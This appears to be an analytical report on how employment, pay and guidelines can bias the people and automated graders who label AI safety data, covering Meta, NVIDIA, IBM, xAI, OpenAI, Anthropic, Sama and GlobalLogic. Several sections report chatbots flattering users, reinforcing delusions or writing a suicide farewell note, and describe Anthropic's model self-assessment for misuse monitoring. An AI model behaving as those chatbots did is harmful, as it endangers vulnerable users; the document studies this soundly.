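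The pattern also has an innocent explanation, because the companies were enforcing different policies. OpenAI's tool had no category for illegal drugs, and it scored 0.085 on Meta's drug-related prompts, compared with 0.944 for Llama Guard. Meta also had an unusual rule on suicide. If a user expressed an intent to harm themselves, Meta counted a reply as unsafe unless it linked to health resources, even if it was entirely supportive. A filter that passed a supportive reply without a link would be wrong under Meta's rule but could be right under another company's. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that differing policies make fair comparison difficult.

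Further figures in the paper favor the innocent explanation. Of the prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged at a standard cutoff, Meta's labelers had marked 87.4% as unsafe, nearly the same precision as Llama Guard's 88.0%. If the red team had been overlooking harms that OpenAI's tool could detect, more of the tool's flags would have looked like false alarms. The tool did much worse on recall, catching 25.0% of the unsafe prompts compared with Llama Guard's 86.4%. A narrower policy or a higher bar for flagging would explain that gap.

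Policy differences may not explain the whole gap, though. Both companies' policies covered violence and hate, yet on those prompts Llama Guard scored 0.857 and OpenAI's tool 0.666. The rest could come from the labelers' habits, from finer differences in the rules, or from OpenAI's tool being less suited to conversations with a chatbot. Meta could have tested whether the labelers' habits mattered by having outsiders apply its written guidelines to the same test items. If Llama Guard's lead had persisted on the outsiders' labels, those habits would have been an unlikely cause. Inan and colleagues report no such check, and they do not say how many people labeled the data or how often those people agreed. Meta kept the dataset private, so nobody else could run the check.

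### NVIDIA's twelve annotators

NVIDIA, the AI chip maker, also develops safety filters. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of who labeled the data for one of them. About twelve annotators worked on the project at any given time. Four had engineering backgrounds, in fields such as robotics and gaming, and eight came from creative writing, some with specialties in linguistics or film. All lived in the United States. They volunteered for the project, and the leads considered their skills, availability and willingness to read toxic material. The annotators had regular individual meetings where they could say if they were no longer comfortable with the work.

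At least three annotators labeled each item without seeing one another's answers. Two or three times a week, the project leads rechecked a random 15 of every 100 completed items and sent back corrections with short explanations. The annotators also attended group training every two weeks and had at least a full working day between batches to correct their own labels. With these measures in place, they agreed about 74% of the time.

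These checks should catch careless work, and the independent first labels give some protection against groupthink. But the corrections also pass on the leads' interpretation of the guidelines to every annotator. If the leads had a blind spot, the audits would have increased agreement among annotators without correcting the blind spot.

NVIDIA discloses less about its annotators' employment than about their backgrounds. The 2024 paper thanks a "Data Factory Team", describes a labeling tool that the organization used for internal projects, and says the annotators signed a form connected to the organization's code of conduct. This suggests that they were NVIDIA staff or worked closely under its management. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) call them "paid professional annotators" in the follow-up, *AEGIS2.0*, which could mean employees or contractors. They list the annotators' personal views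 and cultural backgrounds as a possible source of bias. Neither account of the annotators mentions NVIDIA shares or any other financial stake.

Much of the advantage a company has on its own labels seems to come from where it draws the line between safe and unsafe. On NVIDIA's test set, Ghosh and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool scored 0.895 on the precision-recall measure Meta used, but only 0.34 on F1, which combines precision and recall at a single cutoff. OpenAI's tool therefore ranked items by danger in roughly the right order, but drew the line in a very different place from NVIDIA's annotators. Llama Guard scored 0.930 on the first measure and 0.62 on F1. After NVIDIA trained it further on its own labels, the first score rose only slightly, to 0.941, while F1 rose to 0.85.

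That F1 score is for a version trained to treat doubtful items as unsafe. NVIDIA's annotators could mark an item "Needs Caution" when they could not tell whether it was harmful. A second version, which the company trained to treat those items as safe, had an F1 of 0.76. Both versions used the same annotator labels, so the difference came from someone else's decision about how to use them.

The 2025 paper compares NVIDIA's new filter with WildGuard, a filter from a group led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. On NVIDIA's test prompts, NVIDIA's filter scored 0.868 and WildGuard 0.819. On WildGuard's test prompts, WildGuard scored 0.889 and NVIDIA's filter 0.821. (On the replies in WildGuard's test set, the two were almost tied.) WildGuard thus had an advantage on its own labeled prompts even though a nonprofit research group has less to gain commercially from a high score. Any organization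 that trains and tests a filter on labels made under one set of rules is likely to have this advantage, so the advantage alone does not show a conflict of interest.

IBM instead used labelers from an outside firm, DataForce, for its Granite Guardian filters, according to Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) in *Granite Guardian*. IBM published details of 18 of them, including education, ethnicity, region and, for many, age. It also published how often labelers agreed on each kind of harm, with scores for replies ranging from 0.670 for attempts to manipulate a model (jailbreaking) to 0.883 for unethical behavior. Readers can therefore see which labels to trust least, which a single average like NVIDIA's 74% would hide. IBM still paid DataForce and published the guidelines the labelers worked under, so the labels were not independent of the company.

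All three companies used prompts from Anthropic's published conversations. If they released their labels for the prompts they have in common, anyone could see where the companies disagree, but would still need to work out which disagreements come from differences in policy.

### xAI's tutors

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, staff called "AI tutors" write and rate answers for the Grok chatbot. Business Insider reported in February 2025, based on internal documents and interviews with workers, that xAI instructed tutors in training material to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. The material also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, which were grouped as "social phobias".

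Musk had publicly promised a chatbot that would be less "woke" than its competitors, and the instructions matched that promise. Some tutors objected, but a tutor who applied the instructions was following the rules, regardless of the tutor's own politics. Musk's interest as owner reached the labels through the guidelines. A company that told its labelers to reward progressive answers would create the same problem. Every developer has to give its labelers some rule about political content, and xAI's was unusual mainly because it so openly favored one side of a current political argument.

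This evidence shows what xAI told its tutors, but not how their labels changed or whether Grok's measured safety changed with them. To find that out, a researcher would need labels on the same answers from people working under different instructions.

The tutors also had little job security. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 people, about a third of its data annotation team. Many had just taken tests that the company said would help decide their future roles. xAI said it was cutting back on general tutors and planned to increase its number of specialists tenfold. That reason is plausible, and there is no public evidence that anyone lost a job for giving an unwelcome label. Still, a tutor who has watched hundreds of colleagues leave has reason to give the labels that managers seem to want.

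### What disagreement can cost an employee

A labeler who thinks the guidelines are too lenient can tell a manager. If the manager disagrees, the labeler can either keep quiet or tell someone outside the company, but telling an outsider can have serious consequences for the labeler.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the equity at stake made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

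These terms applied to departing employees generally, not to labelers in particular, and according to Altman, OpenAI never carried out the threat, though such a threat can still deter people from speaking. Shares normally give employees a financial interest in good news about the company. These terms also gave them a financial interest in their own silence.

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, especially about unreleased models, but outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, including about labels they think are wrong.

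A California law, SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report violations of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The law would give most routine labelers little help. It covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could include a red-teamer but probably not someone who rates ordinary conversations. A labeler who believes that the company's rule on self-harm is too lenient would also have trouble showing a catastrophic risk, which is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The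 law protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR.

### The case for in-house labeling

Developers have good reasons to use their own staff despite these pressures. One is that employees who work near the people who wrote the labeling policy can ask what they meant, which helps because guidelines never cover every case. At NVIDIA, researchers kept in close contact with the labeling team, and the leads regularly updated a list of answers to common questions. Staff can also start applying a changed rule the same day.

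Expertise is another reason to use employees as labelers, because companies have already hired some of the people who know most about misuse of their models. A red-teamer who has spent months trying to break a model may recognize that an apparently harmless request is one step in a longer attack. Only a specialist can tell whether a list of laboratory steps would work, and a wrong label could lead to the release of a dangerous model if it is too lenient or block legitimate medical research if it is too strict.

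Some of the material should not be shared widely. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous, real users' conversations are private, and an unreleased model's replies are commercially sensitive. The Next Web reported that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted contractors who used models with biological-weapons filters off. The report illustrates the risk of outsourcing such work. Companies can vet and supervise their own staff more easily, and can offer them more support when the material is disturbing.

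In-house labeling may produce stricter results. A red team's job is to find failures, and its members may get more credit for finding a harmful reply than for passing a safe one. Their professional pride could lead them to label strictly even when lenient labels would benefit the company financially.

These arguments are strongest for dangerous or confidential material, and much of what staff label is neither. The prompts in Meta's dataset were public, so outsiders could have read them without learning any company secrets. More than half of those that the red team marked unsafe fell under criminal planning, which covers crimes such as theft and arson. Meta's internal model wrote the replies, which may have been a reason for caution, but Meta could have tested the filter on replies from a released model. The argument that employees know the policy also depends on how hard the policy is to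 teach, and two early studies provide some evidence about that.

### How often staff and outsiders agree

For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI hired contractors to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers trained the contractors closely, answered their questions and gave them feedback. The contractors then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two rates are roughly equal.

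*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the more helpful one in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model. Anthropic deliberately gave them loose instructions and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. If chance agreement is 50%, the 63% figure corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, compared with about 0.54 for OpenAI's contractors.

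The gap cannot be attributed to training alone, because the tasks differed and judging harm may be harder than judging summaries. But the OpenAI result shows that outsiders can learn a company's standard for at least some tasks, which weakens the claim that only staff can apply it.

Neither study can show whether employment biases labels. Almost nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from preferring one summary of a Reddit post to another, and training contractors to match the researchers would also teach them any bias the researchers shared. The lower agreement at Anthropic is ambiguous too, because the crowdworkers may have misjudged the replies or noticed harms that the researchers did not.

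A better experiment would give staff and outsiders the same replies and guidelines, and hide from both groups which company's model wrote each reply. No published study appears to have done this for safety labels, so readers have to infer the effect of working for the developer from indirect evidence such as the Llama Guard scores.

### Agreement through discussion and filtering

When labelers disagree, a company can ask them to talk it over, or it can keep only the items they are sure about. Anthropic did both for TASTE, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Like safety labels, these judgments have no right answer that anyone can look up. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE* that human judgment has to serve as the truth in such cases, so they measure quality by how often people agree.

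Baig and colleagues recruited ten raters from outside Anthropic and paid them professional rates. The raters were researchers from MATS, a fellowship program in AI safety, and Constellation, an independent research center, with six months to four years of experience in the field. But Anthropic ran the study, one of its models wrote the proposals, and some of the raters may have hoped to work for a developer one day.

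Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, discussed their differences, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the members of the other pair. This was sensible, because two people who have just talked often agree because one persuaded the other.

Before discussion, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgments was 49%. Baig and colleagues found an improvement only among judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Agreement in that group rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, though the second figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Keeping only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement again, to 83%, but left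 just 18 comparisons.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, including pairs written in response to different questions. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with its gold labels 77% of the time. A more common method gives 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the pairs.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers could agree and still be wrong. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems, and 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A conversation can bring people closer on these points without giving them new evidence. If all ten researchers had overrated a fashionable technique, discussion and filtering could have made the labels more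 consistent but still wrong.

Filtering is especially risky when a company applies it to safety labels, because it removes close calls like the padlock reply. A labeler's stake can influence the result most in these cases, and they may include a large share of a model's real failures. A developer that tested only on clear cases could report high agreement and a low failure rate, and both figures would be accurate for the items that remained.

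### Graders that learn from a company's own labels

Automated graders can apply a company's standard to many more items than people have read. Such graders produced some of the labels in NVIDIA's second dataset. The dataset's annotators had labeled whole conversations, so when they marked one unsafe, NVIDIA still had to determine whether the chatbot's reply was harmful or only the user's request. Three language models voted on the question. Ghosh and colleagues chose the models and their instructions by how closely the results matched WildGuard's labels, so some of the dataset's gold labels for replies reflect another organization's judgment as well as NVIDIA's.

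Anthropic relies more on its own models. The company says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that its models grade Claude's replies against its usage policy, with human review as an additional check. In October 2026 it described another method, self-assessment, for finding misuse in real conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the user's request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it.

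On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger Anthropic classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. These figures measure how well one Anthropic system matches another. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the training examples after reading the company's safety rules. Later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to that model's.

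Such a score can overstate how much harm self-assessment catches. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags only 50 of them. If self-assessment flags 39 of those 50 and none of the others, its score is 78%, although it has caught only 39% of the harmful conversations. If it also flags some of the other 50, those count as false alarms, even though it has correctly caught harm that the stronger classifier missed.

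Anthropic also has evidence that does not depend on this comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The method clearly finds real harm, and Anthropic has strong reasons to want it to. But these findings do not show how much harm both systems miss. Estimating that would require people to read a random sample of conversations that neither system had flagged. Reviewers using Anthropic's rules could find where the models had misapplied them, but finding harms that the rules omit would require reviewers who use a different standard.

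## Clinicians paid by OpenAI grade its replies to users in distress

Doctors and psychologists label data by professional standards that no AI company wrote. In 2025, OpenAI enlisted more than 170 of them to help improve ChatGPT's replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, or who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Clinicians from this group helped describe what a good reply looks like and graded the model's replies, and OpenAI published the improvement they found. The stakes of such labels have since risen. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 (Axios, *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026), and eight more states followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

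### What the clinicians did

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. The 170 who worked on this project each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies to mental health prompts, analyzing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and giving general advice. OpenAI combined its definitions of desired and undesired behavior into detailed guides, which outside experts reviewed. It used the guides to train the model and measure the results.

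The figure of 170 therefore counts everyone who helped, and OpenAI did not publish the number who graded. The graders were psychiatrists and psychologists, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI published two other measures of improvement alongside theirs:

| | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
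|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians' grades: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o** | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| **Estimate for ordinary use: fewer noncompliant replies than GPT-5 in August** | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| **Automated tests: compliant replies, August to October** | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The headline claim, a reduction of 65% to 80%, comes from the middle row. It is an estimate from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, but OpenAI put it in the same sentence as the 170 experts, so a reader could easily mistake it for the clinicians' finding. The estimate uses a different baseline, the August version of GPT-5, and counts every reply that does not "fully comply" with OpenAI's guides, which may be a stricter standard than the clinicians' "undesired". The clinicians compared the new model with "previous models", but OpenAI published only the comparison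 with GPT-4o.

The automated scores may also make older models look worse than they are, because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around its existing models' failures. It built its later tests for GPT-6 Astra the same way. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 20% of prompts, and a company builds a test from the first model's failures. The first model will score 0% on those recorded replies and the second about 80%, so the selection can distort comparisons between models as well as error rates. The clinicians also graded "challenging" conversations. If OpenAI picked those from GPT-4o's failures, part of the 39% to 52% would come from that selection, however fair the graders were.

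### What 71–77% agreement means for the improvement

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How impressive that is depends on the base rate, the share of all graded replies that they marked undesired, and OpenAI did not publish it. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time and each marks the same share undesired, Cohen's kappa could take very different values:

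| Share marked undesired | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

At a base rate of 15%, then, the clinicians would have agreed no more often than people assigning labels at random. OpenAI called their reliability "fair", which on a widely used scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If the company meant the word in that sense, the clinicians marked around 21% to 32% of the replies undesired (or 68% to 79%, because the formula treats the two labels alike). This is only a guess from one adjective. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, report both raw agreement (83.3%) and kappa (0.667) between a majority of their experts and an automated judge, so readers can calculate that chance agreement was about 50%.

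How much a 39% reduction matters also depends on the base rate, because it could be a fall from 50% of replies to 30.5% or from 10% to 6.1%. If each model wrote half of the 677 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be about 26% to 50% in the first case. In the second, it would run from a 64% reduction to a slight increase, so chance alone could explain the result.

Careless or inconsistent grading usually makes a real difference look smaller, so disagreement between clinicians does not by itself mean that OpenAI overstated the improvement. For example, if the true share of undesired replies fell from 40% to 20%, and each clinician mislabeled a random 15% of replies, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. They would record a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of about a third instead of half.

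A lean toward the newer model would have the opposite effect. Suppose two clinicians grade 100 replies from each of two equally good models. For each model, they agree that 20 replies are undesired and 54 are fine, but disagree about the other 26. If the person who settles the disagreements counts 13 of GPT-4o's 26 as undesired and 10 of the newer model's, the totals are 33 and 30. The newer model then appears to give 9% fewer undesired replies, even though the two are equally good. To produce a 39% reduction, that person would have to count all 26 of the newer model's disputed replies as fine. Under these assumptions, a mild lean is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it would matter more if fewer replies were clearly undesired.

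OpenAI has not explained how many clinicians graded each reply or how it resolved disagreements between them. With the individual labels, outsiders could check whether it tended to resolve disagreements in the newer model's favor and whether a few graders gave most of the favorable marks.

### Pay, selection and shared standards

Blinding would make such a bias less likely, but OpenAI's report does not mention whether the graders knew which model wrote each reply. Removing the models' names might not have been enough, because an experienced grader can recognize a model's style. A clinician who had written ideal replies might also recognize a model that OpenAI had trained to write similar ones.

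Pay is the most obvious of three features of the arrangement that could create such a bias. OpenAI calls the graders "independent" but does not disclose what it paid them, or even whether it paid all of them. A flat fee for one afternoon would create a much weaker interest than a retainer that the company could decline to renew. Nobody can judge how serious the conflict of interest is without knowing the terms of payment. Clinicians outside the network may also depend on OpenAI for funding, since *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offers up to $2 million to outside researchers.

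Selection can bias a panel even if every member is unpaid and honest. A company could recruit clinicians who already think chatbots help patients, or stop inviting the harshest graders. OpenAI discloses the size of its clinician network, the members' professions and the number of countries they come from, which shows that the network was broad. It does not disclose how it recruited the members, how it chose the graders from among them, or whether anyone left after a disagreement, so readers cannot judge whether the choice of clinicians affected the grades.

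The remaining concern is that clinicians may have graded against standards they helped to write. This can be an advantage, because people who helped write a rule know what it means. But they may also be slow to notice a harm the rule leaves out, and may want their advice to succeed. The phrase "one or more" could mean that 5 graders or all of them had also written ideal replies or advised on the approach, so OpenAI's disclosure shows that this conflict was possible but not how common it was. It is also unclear whether graders applied the company's guides or their own clinical judgment. Their level of agreement was closer to that of the people without detailed rules in the Twitter experiment, but the tasks were so different that this is only a weak hint that they used their own judgment.

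Researchers can publish more than this. The *Nature Medicine* supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) contains the full instructions given to clinician graders and a table of their demographic and professional characteristics.

Clinicians also have reasons to grade honestly. Most of them value their licenses, ethical duties and reputations far more than a consulting fee, and a psychiatrist who excused a reply that encouraged suicide could lose the respect of colleagues. Some may grade strictly because they distrust chatbots that do part of their job. The clinicians disagreed with one another, which suggests that they were not simply approving whatever OpenAI showed them.

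These pressures work better in flagrant cases than in close calls, where a clinician can defend either grade in good conscience. Reputation is a weaker check on graders whose names and individual labels are not public. Professional duties protect a clinician's patients, and ChatGPT users are not the grader's patients. Doctors who run trials for drug companies have similar duties, and researchers still study how sponsorship affects their results.

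### HealthBench and its public labels

OpenAI had been more open five months earlier, in May 2025, when it released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians practicing in 60 countries worked on it, and that physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation. An automated grader checks which criteria a reply meets and adds up the points. The physicians had much the same potential conflicts as the mental health graders, because OpenAI recruited them and would report its own scores on the criteria they wrote. But OpenAI released the data, including physicians' individual labels for a subset of the criteria.

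Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalyzed 60,896 of those labels from 186 physicians. Each label records whether a reply met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, so kappa can be estimated from the 77.5% agreement rate and the roughly 64.6% agreement expected by chance. The result is about 0.36, which is modest even though raw agreement was slightly above the top of the range OpenAI reported for its mental health graders. Kappa can be calculated here only because the 77.0% base rate is public.

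The labels also allow a check for unusually lenient graders. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, overall disagreement barely changed. These results are evidence against favoritism by a few physicians, but they can't rule out a bias that all the physicians shared.

Much of the disagreement had no identifiable cause, but missing information was one factor. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Fuller scenarios might therefore prevent some disagreements without any clinician having to change a professional opinion. Most would remain, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

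Other researchers have reused HealthBench for mental health. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians helped select 610 relevant conversations, and three automated judges from different companies scored 20 models on them. The leading models were statistically tied. Using judges from different companies can correct for a grader that favors its own maker's models, but all three judges still apply criteria written by physicians whom OpenAI recruited. Those criteria also affect the published scores of OpenAI's competitors, since Anthropic and Meta report HealthBench results.

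In September 2026, OpenAI extended this approach by announcing an open mental health benchmark, made with more than 80 licensed experts, in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Outsiders can test the benchmark, but the release does not include the missing details about the 2025 grades.

### How the results compare with outside tests

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran the largest outside test. For a report published in August 2026, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce released the transcripts and scores.

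Transluce has its own ties to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized patterns from real chats, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up another 6%. It received no revenue directly from either company that year, and it has disclosed the terms on which they gave it access. Readers can therefore assess its conflicts much better than those of OpenAI's clinicians.

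Transluce's results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Transluce scored whole conversations for particular behaviors, while the clinicians judged more generally whether replies were "undesired". The newest models it tested came out months after the October version of GPT-5. It could test older models only through the interface for software developers, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps.

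GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. That is a reduction of between 48% and 98%, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. Even with those differences, the results support the clinicians' finding that newer models behave better, but they cannot confirm the figure of 39% for psychosis, mania and delusions.

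*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is a smaller experiment that is closer to OpenAI's comparison. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each of 56 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In the chat app, ChatGPT-5 was less flattering and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. Results differed considerably between the app and the developer interface, so a test through one may not predict behavior in the other.

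Outside tests also found failures that a single label could hide. Axios reports that models in the Transluce study increasingly gave helpful and harmful material in the same reply, for example by urging a user to seek support while writing the farewell note the user had asked for. As with the padlock reply, whether that counts as desirable depends on the labeling guidelines. A company that gave credit for urging the user to seek support would report a lower failure rate than one that counted the note as a failure.

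The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide and found that models handled explicit risk better than ambiguous signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Transluce found that newer models connect users with human support more often than older ones did, though they may still do so too rarely.

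OpenAI chose the three areas for which it published clinicians' grades, and even an impartial panel could not have reported failures in areas it was not asked to grade. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots had become much better at responding to suicidal thoughts but consistently missed warning signs of other conditions common among young people, including anxiety, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress.

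## Contract workers at Sama and GlobalLogic: pay, quotas and instructions

Many contract labelers have no other income to fall back on, unlike a psychiatrist who consults for OpenAI and also sees patients. The developer usually sets the labelers' instructions and can stop buying their work, so they may be less independent than they seem, even though they don't own shares in the developer as its employees do. Reporting on Sama and GlobalLogic describes the pressures these workers face, and experiments with crowd workers give some idea of how much such pressures can change a label.

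### Sama's work for OpenAI

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs labelers in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI needed labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructs the project for TIME magazine from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Around three dozen people in Kenya worked in three teams, one for each subject. Sama disputed several of the findings:

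| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages per nine-hour shift** | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| **Take-home pay per hour** | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| **Counseling** | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only join groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also covered its infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

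The dispute over volume matters for the quality of the labels as well as for the workers. At the workers' figure of 150 to 250 passages a shift, a labeler would have 2.2 to 3.6 minutes for each passage, compared with 7.7 minutes at 70 a shift. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. If the workers' figures are right, labelers had to hurry through some passages to have time to read the longest ones properly.

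Labelers earned little extra for working faster. The most junior received a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. By exceeding every target, they could raise their hourly pay by 9%, from $1.32 to $1.44. The bonus for explicit material was worth much more, so their main financial interest was in staying on the project.

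All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse and called the work "torture". OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty.

Perrigo also describes a problem with unclear instructions, which better pay could not have solved. A worker had to classify a story that began with a rape but later left the victim's consent ambiguous, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that records her question contains no reply. She was right to ask, but without an answer she could only guess what the client wanted.

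Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun a separate pilot project collecting images for OpenAI, and a billing document showed that a batch of 1,400 included some that OpenAI's system classed as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the pilot began. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. Workers said managers gave them another reason, a critical TIME article about Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the labelers replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

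Sama stopped doing content moderation and text labeling in 2023. Labelers have since become better organized, but many still lack basic protections. Content moderators formed a union alliance across nine countries in April 2025. The news agency AFP reports that a labelers' association in Kenya, the DLA, is seeking a code of conduct with employment contracts, equitable pay, breaks and psychological support. Most data labelers still work as freelancers or on short contracts. Developers have also hired more highly educated contractors in rich countries, who earn far more than Sama's workers did but have some of the same problems.

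### GlobalLogic's work for Google

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employs people in the United States to rate and rewrite answers from Google's AI products, including the Gemini chatbot. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that generalists started at $16 an hour and "super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, started at $20. One worker, Rachael Sawyer, helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content. GlobalLogic gave her a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She did not sign it, and the company apparently did not pursue the matter.

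In December 2024, the technology site TechCrunch reported a change in the raters' instructions. Under the old rule, which Android Authority quotes, raters who lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or math were to skip the task. Under the new one, they were not to skip such prompts; they were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* attributes the change to Google and gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who gets a specialized cardiology question. Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful, according to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*. Google replied that raters do many kinds of tasks and give useful feedback on more than an answer's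 content.

Google's reply is partly reasonable. Someone who knows no cardiology can tell whether an answer is clear and whether it urges a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, but may give a fluent answer a high mark without recognizing that the dose it recommends is dangerous. The notes would correct for this only if Google used them to discount the affected ratings, and Google did not address that in its statement.

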